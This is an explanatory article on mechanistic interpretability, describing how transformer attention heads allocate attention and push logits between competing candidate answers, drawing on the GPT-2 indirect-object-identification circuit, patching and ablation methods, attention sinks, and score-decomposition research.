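# How attention heads in transformers select an answer and compete over it

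## What an attention head reads and writes

A language model is a program that takes a text and scores every token in its vocabulary, each a word or a fragment of one, by how well it would continue the text. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Their characteristic parts are attention heads, many small units that carry information from one position in the text to another. When a prompt leaves only a few plausible answers, such as two names, some heads raise the score of one candidate while others raise the score of another or lower the score of whichever candidate has the highest score. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow, have traced several such cases head by head.

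The best-known case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how the model GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and, with 12 layers of 12 heads, is tiny next to the models of 2026. But *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, finds later designs such as DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 structurally similar to it. The main changes are in how a model encodes position, how heads share some of their parts, and which activation function the feed-forward layers use.

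### From words to the residual stream

GPT-2 small cuts the prompt into fourteen tokens, one for each word and one for the comma. It looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel. Every later part of the model takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, while the stream itself does no processing.

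Each layer makes two additions, first from its heads and then from a feed-forward layer. In a simplified form of the notation that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, use in their survey of the field:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_{h} \text{head}_h(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

A feed-forward layer transforms the information at each position separately, so only heads can move information between positions. The model predicts the next word from the stream at the last position, the final "to", so the name "Mary", twelve positions back, can influence the prediction only through heads. The feed-forward layers also matter. GPT-2 small still did the task well when Wang and colleagues disabled any single feed-forward layer after the first, but it failed when they disabled all of those layers together.

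### Inside one head

A head working at position $i$ compares the stream there with the stream at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. One learned matrix, $W_Q$, turns $x_i$ into a short vector, the query; another, $W_K$, turns each $x_j$ into a key of the same length, 64 numbers in GPT-2 small. The attention score is their dot product, scaled down, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

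$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Positions after $i$ get no weight, because a mask sets their scores to minus infinity. The division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of query and key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_{\text{head}}$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size would push the softmax into a region where the gradients, on which training depends, almost vanish. (Usage varies: Zhang and colleagues apply the words "attention score" to $a_{ij}$ as well.)

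The weights then set the proportions of a mixture:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

The value matrix $W_V$ extracts a short vector from each position, and the head averages these vectors using the attention weights. The output matrix $W_O$ then expands the average back to 768 numbers, which the model adds to the stream at position $i$. If a head at the final "to" puts nearly all its weight on "Mary", it adds a transformed version of the stream's contents at "Mary" to the stream at "to". These equations omit layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each head reads it.

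Vaswani and colleagues wrote the last step differently, stacking the averaged vectors of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and observed that the product equals the sum of each head's vector times its own block. Because the result is a sum, we can speak of a single head's contribution.

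The four matrices act only in pairs. Scores depend on the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, and the written vector depends on the product $W_O W_V$. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the query-key (QK) circuit, which determines where the head reads, and the second the value-output (OV) circuit, which determines what the head writes from a position it reads. To justify studying them separately, they propose a thought experiment in which one runs the model, records every attention weight, and then runs it again with the weights frozen at those values. In a model without feed-forward layers or normalisation, the logits (the final scores of the tokens) in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, and one can work out what a head would write from any token without having to explain why it read there.

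This factoring limits what one head can do, because a position pushes the output in the same direction no matter which position reads it. If one head reads back to "keep" and helps produce both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in one-layer models.

In deeper models the vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ contain what earlier heads wrote, so an earlier head can change a later head's query, key or value. The model's answer to the Mary prompt depends on this. Wang and colleagues found heads that change the queries of later heads through their output at the final "to", so that the later heads put less weight on "John". They named these S-Inhibition heads. Examining only the later heads' matrices would not reveal this effect.

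### Logits and the logit difference

After the last layer the model normalises the stream at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction $u_t$ for each token $t$. The result is the token's logit, $\ell_t = u_t \cdot \text{LN}(x)$, where LN stands for the normalisation. One more softmax turns all the logits into probabilities. Dividing one candidate's probability by another's cancels everything the two have in common:

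$$\frac{p_{\text{Mary}}}{p_{\text{John}}} = e^{\,\ell_{\text{Mary}} - \ell_{\text{John}}}$$

Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 5 and "John" has a logit of 3. The logit difference is 2, and $e^2$ is about 7.4, so "Mary" is 7.4 times as likely as "John". If these were the only two tokens, their probabilities would be 88% and 12%. Adding 10 to both logits would not change these probabilities. Adding a third token with a logit of 5 would lower "Mary" to 47% and "John" to 6%, but the ratio between them would still be 7.4.

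Real prompts resemble the case with more tokens. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 IOI sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The correct name had a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of the sentences, but its mean probability was only 49%.

The logit difference suits the study of heads because it is nearly additive. Subtracting John's output direction from Mary's leaves a single direction. If the scale of the final normalisation is held fixed, whatever a component adds to the stream along that direction changes the logit difference by a corresponding amount. (The dot product of a head's output with one candidate's direction is the value-output projection.) Probabilities are less suitable because, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise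 the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the rest of the model has already contributed. They also warn that the logit difference rises whether "Mary" gains or "John" loses, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

### Testing what a head causes

Attention weights and projections describe a head's activity. To learn what that activity causes, researchers change the head's output and run the model again.

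Ablation replaces a head's output with something uninformative: a vector of zeros (zero ablation), the head's average output over many prompts (mean ablation), or its output on another prompt drawn at random (resample ablation). If the logit difference then falls, the model was using that output, but the size of the fall is harder to interpret because the replacement has effects of its own. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. They instead averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, which preserves the information that a head outputs a name but erases which name. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage: deletion, the loss of information the head carried, and spoofing, the false or incoherent information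 that the replacement inserts. They searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. On IOI, for the median component, this constant did 33.0% as much harm as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. Most of the harm that the usual methods measure on this task is therefore spoofing. Ablation can also understate the head's contribution, when later components make up for part of the loss (self-repair).

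Activation patching copies a head's output from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. The first uses the clean prompt. The second uses a corrupted one, for instance the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, so that the answer becomes "John". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but overwrites one head's output with its value from the clean run. The head's effect is the share of the logit difference (LD) that it restores:

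$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A positive result shows that the head carries something that differs between these two prompts, so a head that promotes any name at all, Mary or John, will not show up. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of copying also matters. Copying a head's output from clean to corrupted tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying from corrupted to clean tests whether the answer needs it. A null result in one direction does not rule a head out. If the answer requires two heads jointly, restoring only one has no effect, and if either head is enough, corrupting only one has no effect.

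Such misses happen in practice. Zhang and Nanda patched each head of GPT-2 small in turn over 500 IOI prompts and scored the effect by logit difference. Only one of the three main heads that copy the correct name to the output stood out. Wang and colleagues had found all three with path patching, a finer method that changes a head's output only along chosen routes to later parts of the model.

Patching one head at a time also leaves open whether its effect would be the same after another head had changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that single patches generally cannot settle this, and they measured it directly for S-Inhibition heads and the name-copying heads that follow them. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the logit difference when the experimenters force the earlier head's output to $u$ and the later head's to $v$, with 0 for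 a head's normal output. The quantity

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

is zero if the two effects simply add. In the median run its root mean square was 2.62% of the later head's typical effect, although the largest deviation within a run had a median of 17.4%. A repeat on 24 new prompts also found small deviations. This is good evidence, from one small model, that the outputs of two heads combine almost as a sum. It does not cover the way an earlier head alters what a later head reads, since the experimenters held the later head's output fixed.

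A single intervention gives only limited support for a causal claim. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the evidence for a circuit as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples.

### Two places where candidates compete

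Inside one head, positions compete for attention weight. The weights sum to one, so raising the score for "Mary" lowers the weight on "John" and every other position, even if their scores stay the same.

Heads do not share a fixed total in this way. One head may add 1.5 to the logit difference in Mary's favour and another may subtract 1, which leaves 0.5, and neither contribution makes the other smaller. Heads compete here when their contributions have opposite signs. The softmax over the vocabulary makes the candidates' probabilities share a fixed total, but it keeps them in the same order as their logits.

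All the heads in a layer read the same stream before any of them has added to it, so no head receives the output of another in its own layer. Some experimental designs let heads in the same layer interact. Talking-heads attention, reviewed in *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (2026), mixes the scores of different heads before the softmax and their weights after it. The same paper reports that with small learning rates, even an enhanced version fell back to the standard behaviour. *Interleaved Head Attention* (Duvvuri, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) mixes the queries, keys and values of all heads. Another change to the standard design, studied in *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), gives the model several residual streams instead of one.

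In a standard transformer, a head can respond only to the output of heads in earlier layers. Wang and colleagues label heads by layer and number. In GPT-2 small, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 push the logit difference towards the correct name, and head 10.7 pushes it back. Head 10.7 can respond to what 9.6 and 9.9 have written, but not to what 10.0 writes, because 10.0 is in the same layer.

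## How one head divides its attention among candidates

A head's attention weights come from the same softmax formula as token probabilities, so the ratio between the weights of positions X and Y likewise depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$\frac{a_X}{a_Y} = e^{\,s_X - s_Y}$$

If X scores 1 higher than Y, it gets 2.7 times Y's weight, and if it scores 3 higher, it gets 20 times. Each weight also depends on the scores at the other positions. Suppose a head gives candidate X a score of 4, candidate Y a score of 3, and the first token of the prompt, which has nothing to do with the answer, a score of 5. The first row of the table shows the resulting weights. Each later row changes one of the original scores.

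| Scores of X, Y and the idle token | Weight of X | Weight of Y | Weight of the idle token | Ratio of X to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 5 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 | 2.7 |
| 4, **1**, 5 | 0.265 | 0.013 | 0.721 | 20.1 |
| **6**, 3, 5 | 0.705 | 0.035 | 0.259 | 20.1 |
| 4, 3, **0** | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 | 2.7 |

Lowering Y's score from 3 to 1 reduces its weight by 0.077. The other positions divide this in proportion to the weight they already hold, so the idle token gains 0.056 and X only 0.021. Raising X's score by 2 instead produces the same 20 to 1 ratio of X to Y, but X also takes weight from the idle token, and its weight nearly triples. The same ratio between two candidates can therefore leave the preferred one with very different amounts of the head's attention.

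Only the idle token's score changes in the last row. X still has 2.7 times Y's weight, but the difference between their weights grows from 0.155 to 0.456. If the head writes equally strong support for whichever candidate it reads, its net push towards X is now about three times as strong.

### Attention sinks

Trained transformers that predict each token from the ones before it tend to put a disproportionate share of their attention on the first few tokens, especially the very first, as Gladia Research Group's *Attention sinks from the graph perspective* describes. Researchers call these positions attention sinks. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head has to put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant.

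In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found that head 19.1 of GPT-2 Medium attends to the repeated name in IOI prompts. But on a task about coloured objects, the same head put most of its attention on the first token and typically less than 5% on the colour words.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) note in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* that sinks often carry no relevant meaning but have proved important for model performance. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) compared language models that differ in small design choices and found that those with stronger sinks tended to do better on long texts, though the correlation was moderate (R² = 0.38) and doesn't establish that sinks were the cause. *FocuSFT* (2026) treats attention to sinks as wasted. After standard fine-tuning, only 13.5% of the attention it measured went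 to the content of the context, and a modified training procedure raised this to 41.4%. These findings are compatible because a sink lets a head output little when no relevant token is present, but weakens its output when one is.

### What makes a head sharp

A position whose score is $\Delta$ below the highest score gets a weight of at most $e^{-\Delta}$, which is less than 0.7% at a gap of 5. *SSA* (2025) uses this bound to explain why softmax puts nearly all the weight on one position once the gaps are large enough.

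Sharpness therefore depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling all three scores in the example, to 8, 6 and 10, squares every ratio, so X now has 7.4 times the weight of Y and the idle token takes 87% of the total. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved a limit on the spread, the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores. The spread cannot exceed a quantity proportional to the largest singular values of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ (the most that each matrix can stretch a vector) and to the lengths of the vectors they act on. Layer normalisation limits those lengths, so a head can become sharp only if its matrices contain large weights. Some models also normalise the queries and keys before taking the dot product, which limits the scores further. Models that did this in the *Cracks in the Foundation* comparison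 put less attention on the tokens they had to retrieve.

Training can push a head towards a single position even when the task does not require it. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, analysed a stripped-down head that learns one score $s_i$ and one value vector for each of a fixed set of positions. Let $u_i$ measure how much the value at position $i$ helps with the task. For a two-way classification task, training in very small steps changes these quantities roughly as follows:

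$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} \propto a_i\Big(u_i - \sum_k a_k u_k\Big), \qquad \frac{du_i}{dt} \propto a_i$$

The value at a position with more weight improves faster, and a position whose value is better than average gains score and therefore weight. In the limit, one position holds all the weight, although many spread-out solutions would fit the task equally well. The effect occurs only when scores and values are learned together. Varre and colleagues connect it to sinks through an experiment on small transformers, where a sink formed under softmax attention but not under sigmoid or linear attention. A real head processes different tokens in every prompt, so the theorem describes a tendency and doesn't predict how sharp a particular head will be.

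For that we need measurements, and most studies report entropy:

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \log a_j$$

If a head spreads its weight evenly over $m$ positions, $H$ is $\log m$, so $e^H$ is a rough count of the positions it is reading. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plotted entropy for individual heads and found that in some it stays very low for every query, while in others it varies with the query. "Winner-take-all" is accurate for the first group and only sometimes for the second. The heads that copy the correct name in the IOI task lie in between, with an average weight of 0.59 on that name. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) points out that low entropy shows that attention is concentrated, but not that the head is reading anything relevant. For example, a head that puts all its weight on a sink has an entropy of zero.

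### How weight spreads as prompts grow

Suppose the best candidate leads each of $n-1$ other positions by the same gap $g$. Its weight is

$$a_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-g}}$$

With a gap of 5, the best candidate gets 94% of the weight against 10 rivals, 13% against 1,000 and 0.15% against 100,000, because the rivals' small weights add up. To keep 90% against 1,000 rivals, the gap must be 9.1, and each tenfold increase in rivals raises the required gap by 2.3.

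Veličković and colleagues proved that any softmax head's attention must eventually spread out as the prompt gets longer. In a transformer with a finite vocabulary, a given head's scores stay within fixed bounds however long the prompt is. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, no position can have a weight above $e^{\delta}/n$, which falls to zero as the number of positions $n$ grows. They also trained a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention focused sharply on the right item at that size, but spread out as they repeatedly doubled the number of items. Forcing a trained head to take only its top-scoring position doesn't solve the problem, because on larger sets the wrong item may have the highest score.

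How soon the limit takes effect depends on the spread. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured spreads from 2.28 to 14.78 in Gemma 2B, a small Google model from 2024, with an average of 5.69. A spread of 5.69 caps the weight of any one token among 4,000 at about 7%, while a spread of 14.78 allows more than 99%. In the larger Gemma 7B, the average was similar, but the highest value was 32.74. At that spread, the bound doesn't meaningfully restrict the weight until the prompt exceeds 100 trillion tokens. Sharp heads can therefore exist at any prompt length used in practice, although the theorem rules them out at unlimited length.

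More recent measurements nevertheless show the effect at ordinary lengths. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) found that mean entropy in a model with standard attention rose from 4.44 at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000. By the rough count above, that is from about 85 positions to about 1,180, a fourteenfold increase for a text eight times as long. The paper describes this dilution as an important bottleneck when a model handles longer texts than it trained on. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained on longer sequences had lower entropy, and so less dilution, at every length tested.

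### How GPT-2 small directs attention to the right name

Many IOI prompts have fewer than twenty tokens, so dilution is a minor problem there. The difficulty is that both names are plausible things to copy, and "John" even appears twice. Wang and colleagues traced how the model resolves this:

1. At the second "John", two groups of heads respond to the repetition. Duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after it, "went", where an earlier head has already written that the preceding word was "John". Both groups add information about the position of the first "John" to the stream.
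2. At the final "to", four S-Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51 and copy this information to the last position.
3. The name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) compute their queries from the stream at the last position. With the copied information in it, their queries match "John" less well relative to "Mary".
4. The name movers put most of their weight on "Mary" and copy that name towards the output.

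Path patching provides the causal evidence for the third step. Wang and colleagues went through the earlier heads one at a time, replacing only each head's contribution to the name movers' queries with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. The four S-Inhibition heads stood out because replacing their contributions markedly reduced the logit difference. When they replaced all four at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John".

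The S-Inhibition heads could pass on the name itself ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the name in this position"). To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues built sentences that reversed one and left the other intact. Both signals had an effect, the position signal a larger one, and together they accounted for the whole average difference in attention between "Mary" and the first "John". The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Changing the position in those heads' outputs reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

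The account also predicts a way to mislead the model. If the model rejects whichever name is repeated, repeating the correct name should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the figure was 0.4%. This supports the general idea, though the S-Inhibition heads then also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis does not cover. Nor did the researchers explain why these heads attend to the second "John" in the first place. (When they disabled the name movers, other heads largely took over the copying.)

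### The same heads on a different task

Merullo and colleagues looked for the mechanism beyond sentences about Mary and John, because one limited to those sentences would tell us little about how heads choose between candidates. They first found the IOI circuit again in GPT-2 Medium. They then gave the model prompts listing three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asked for the colour of one. The model always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

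The two tasks shared about 78% of their most important heads, including the heads that do the final copying. The main difference was in what set the copying heads' queries. In the colour task, "content gatherer" heads copied information from the question to the last position, which indicated which colour to read. When the researchers stopped these heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The inhibition heads were also active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so didn't help select the right one.

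The researchers then supplied the missing guidance by forcing three inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13) and head 19.1, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and every answer that had been right before stayed right. Changing only the inhibition heads brought accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only head 19.1 brought it to 78.1%.

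The inhibition heads worked largely through the copying heads, as the IOI circuit predicts. On prompts the model had already answered correctly, the copying heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. We would expect the gain to be smaller than the loss, because the softmax also gives some of the freed attention to other positions. The experiment shows that these heads can steer the choice among candidates in a second task, but not that GPT-2 Medium uses them this way unaided, since the researchers had to know the wrong answers to direct the heads to them.

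### Tracing a score to its causes

These experiments identify which heads alter a name mover's attention. To find out what in their output does so, we can take the score itself apart. The stream at each position is a sum of earlier outputs. If the stream at the reading position is $p_1 + p_2$ and the stream at the candidate is $r_1 + r_2$, then with $\Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$ the score is a sum of four products:

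$$s = \frac{p_1^\top\Omega r_1 + p_1^\top\Omega r_2 + p_2^\top\Omega r_1 + p_2^\top\Omega r_2}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The split is exact for any choice of parts, so the practical problem is to choose parts that are meaningful and few enough to inspect.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied attention in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using features from sparse autoencoders. These auxiliary networks learn to rewrite the stream as a sum of a few active directions, called features, many of which a person can interpret. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". Part of the relevant heads' score for the first "Sally" came from a feature at that position that marks the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed this feature only from those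 heads' keys, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. In a similar prompt about Aunt Mary Sue, two products of query and key features contributed separately to the score for "Sue". One matched "Mary" in the query with "the token after Mary" in the key, and the other matched features for aunts' and uncles' names in both.

Contributions to a candidate's score add, so their effects on the ratio of attention weights multiply. If two features each raise a candidate's score by 1.5 relative to its rival's, either one alone would give it about 4.5 times the rival's weight, and both together would give it about 20 times.

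Another way to choose the parts needs no auxiliary network. The singular value decomposition writes $\Omega$ as a sum of simple terms:

$$\Omega = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each term compares one direction on the query side, $u_k$, with one on the key side, $v_k$. GPT-2 small has at most 64 such terms per head. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) set aside terms that cancel out and found that, on IOI prompts, 20 or fewer of the remaining terms, and often only two or three, account for a head's score. This let them trace much of the circuit from a single run of the model by checking which earlier heads had written along those directions. They considered only cases where a head put more than half its weight on one token, and they left out the feed-forward layers and all attention to the first token, which is the most common sink.

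Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, applied the same decomposition to what the S-Inhibition heads write. In each of the four heads, one or two directions carried most of the signal to name mover 9.9. Deleting the strongest direction from a single head generally cut the name mover's preference for the right name by 7 to 14%, although head 7.3 had little effect. They also replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of one such direction. The sign of the multiple determined whether the name mover avoided the first or second name, regardless of which was correct. The substituted vector contained nothing from the prompt, so this is direct evidence for the position signal. The result also suggests why the model has trouble with long lists. It represents positions in a list within a space of about three dimensions, which becomes crowded when the list is long. Adjusting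 the representations in that space often improved recall from a list by more than 20%.

A breakdown of one candidate's score leaves out the other candidates' scores. A feature that adds 2 to every position's score changes no attention weights, even if it looks large in the breakdown. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly explain the competition between positions. It shows negative contributions and contributions at other positions, but someone has to search through them by hand.

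Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, tried to account for competing tokens. They looked for the smallest set of earlier outputs, and the fewest directions, without which a head would not have attended to a given token. To keep the arithmetic linear, they replaced the softmax with "relative attention", which their conference poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines as a token's score minus the average score of all the other tokens. The method recovered circuits comparable to earlier ones and also found signals that send attention to sinks. But the average does not reflect the strongest competitor well. In the table above, X starts with a relative attention of 0, because its score of 4 is the average of 3 and 5. Lowering Y's score to 1 raises X's relative attention to 1, yet X's weight increases only from 0.245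 to 0.265, because the idle token still takes most of the weight.

Their later method, in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), drops the approximation. It ranks each signal by its effect on the actual softmax weight, then removes signals in order until the weight falls below a threshold. This cut the average number of connections in the IOI circuits from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B.

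The new method also complicates the account of inhibition. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". S-Inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching feature at the final "to", and the match makes name mover 9.9 attend to "Kelly". At least part of the "inhibition" of Jack is therefore promotion of Kelly. This promotion can also take weight from a sink, as in the third row of the table. When the correct name comes first, head 9.9 receives different signals, based on more general cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues treat the labels as suggestive, because a language model both wrote and judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B passed their test of interpretability. The method also does not trace what caused a feed-forward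 layer to write a signal.

These name-completion results all come from small models. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) studied two somewhat larger ones, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Its method compares how queries relate to keys that match on one chosen property with how they relate to keys that don't, and the difference isolates the directions that encode the property. In one test, the prompt placed nine objects in labelled boxes, and the model had to say which box held a particular object. The heads that found the right box used two properties: the object's place in the order of mention, encoded in two or three dimensions, and its identity, encoded in nine or ten. Swapping one property between the keys of the right box and a wrong one moved part of the attention to the wrong box, swapping both moved most of it,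 and swapping random directions had almost no effect. The method requires researchers to guess the relevant properties in advance, and part of each attention score remained unexplained.

A single head may also be too small a unit of analysis. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in Anthropic's 2025 research update *Progress on Attention*, trained an auxiliary network to reproduce the output of an attention layer in an 18-layer model. When they let each feature draw on only one head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, which suggests that models spread one attention behaviour over several heads. They also tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of matching query and key features. The reconstructions relied almost entirely on about a thousand features for continuing repeated sequences, and they were not accurate enough. The researchers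 described why models attend where they do as their largest open problem, and gave the choice among multiple-choice answers as their example. Anthropic's work on this problem continues in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents an interactive tool for investigating individual heads in large models.

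## What a head writes toward each candidate

A head that reads "Mary" raises Mary's logit only if the vector it then writes points along Mary's output direction. The value-output projection measures this, as the dot product of the head's output with the output direction $u_c$ of a candidate $c$. Written as a sum over the positions the head reads, it is:

$$\phi(c) = \sum_j a_j\,\big(u_c \cdot W_O W_V x_j\big)$$

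Each position adds to $\phi(c)$ its attention weight times a number that depends on what the head writes from that position. If that number is negative, more attention to the position lowers the candidate's logit. Dividing $\phi(c)$ by the scale of the final normalisation converts it into logits. Researchers call splitting a logit among a model's components in this way direct logit attribution.

For two candidates, we subtract one projection from the other:

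$$\phi(A) - \phi(B) = \sum_j a_j\,\big((u_A - u_B) \cdot W_O W_V x_j\big)$$

This is the head's share of the logit difference. The table works through it with invented numbers for a head that copies names.

| Position read | Attention weight | Push towards Mary and John at full attention | Contribution to Mary | Contribution to John | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 0.6 | 4 and 1 | 2.40 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
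| "John" | 0.1 | 1 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| First token | 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 2.56 | 1.06 | 1.50 |

The head raises Mary's logit by 1.5 more than John's. It raises both because part of what it writes supports names in general. If all its attention moved to "John", it would favour John by 3 with the same matrices. Subtracting John's contribution from Mary's for every other component accounts for the rest of the logit difference.

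*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) used this contrast to sort heads when a model chose between a capital city it had memorised and a different city given in the prompt. Head 15.7 favoured the memorised city, and head 19.14 favoured the one in the prompt. Multiplying the output of head 15.7 by −0.7 switched the answer to the prompt's city in 86% of the cases where the model had first given the memorised one, so the score had identified a head that affected the answer.

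*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) applied the score to five models of up to 7 billion parameters. It used the projection to find the head that most favoured the model's answer over the rival, then highlighted words using that head's attention weights alone. When the prompt contained two passages, the top five highlights removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which passage the model had followed. Highlights chosen by replacing words one at a time and measuring the change in the answer's logit removed 17.9%. But with long passages, the attention-based highlights tended to favour the first passage even when the answer came from the second.

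### Weights, outputs and positions

Researchers can compute a projection from a head's weights alone, from its output on a prompt, or separately for each position the head attends to, and the three methods support different claims.

The quantity $u_t \cdot W_O W_V e_s$, where $e_s$ is the starting vector of token $s$, can be computed without a prompt. It gives the push towards token $t$ if the head put all its attention on $s$. It doesn't show whether the head ever attends to $s$, and it leaves out everything earlier layers add to the stream. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses a variant that projects each token's output direction onto the space of directions that a head can read or write, and lists the tokens with the longest projections. The list shows which tokens the head is suited to affect, but since lengths have no sign,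 it doesn't show whether the head raises or lowers their logits.

On an actual prompt, $\phi(c)$ includes the attention weights and the contents of the stream. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) averaged such projections over many examples for a model trained on a number-placement puzzle with rows, columns and boxes. Individual heads specialised in particular regions of the grid, where they lowered the logits of digits already present and raised those of missing digits. In a mean-ablation test of a head specialised in columns 4 to 6, the measured suppression was 1.43 logits in those columns and −0.17 in a control.

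Keeping the terms of the sum separate shows which positions in the prompt the support comes from. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums the terms over whole stretches of the prompt to compare how much two sources of text contribute to the next token. But a large contribution from a position doesn't prove that the word there was its source, because the position can also hold information from other words. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" in "a real laugh". An earlier head had read the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia into the stream at that "a", and the later head responded to the mismatch between countries. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

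### Why attention weight alone misleads

Two heads can read the same words and write entirely different vectors. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate this with a text that connects Yuki with the Eiffel Tower and a question whose answer is "Yuki". One head puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower", but its written vector is perpendicular to Yuki's output direction, so it contributes about 0. Another puts only 0.08 there but contributes 1.3, because each unit of its attention is worth about 16 in Yuki's direction. A ranking by attention would select the first head, and a ranking by projection the second. (These values are illustrative and not measurements from a model.)

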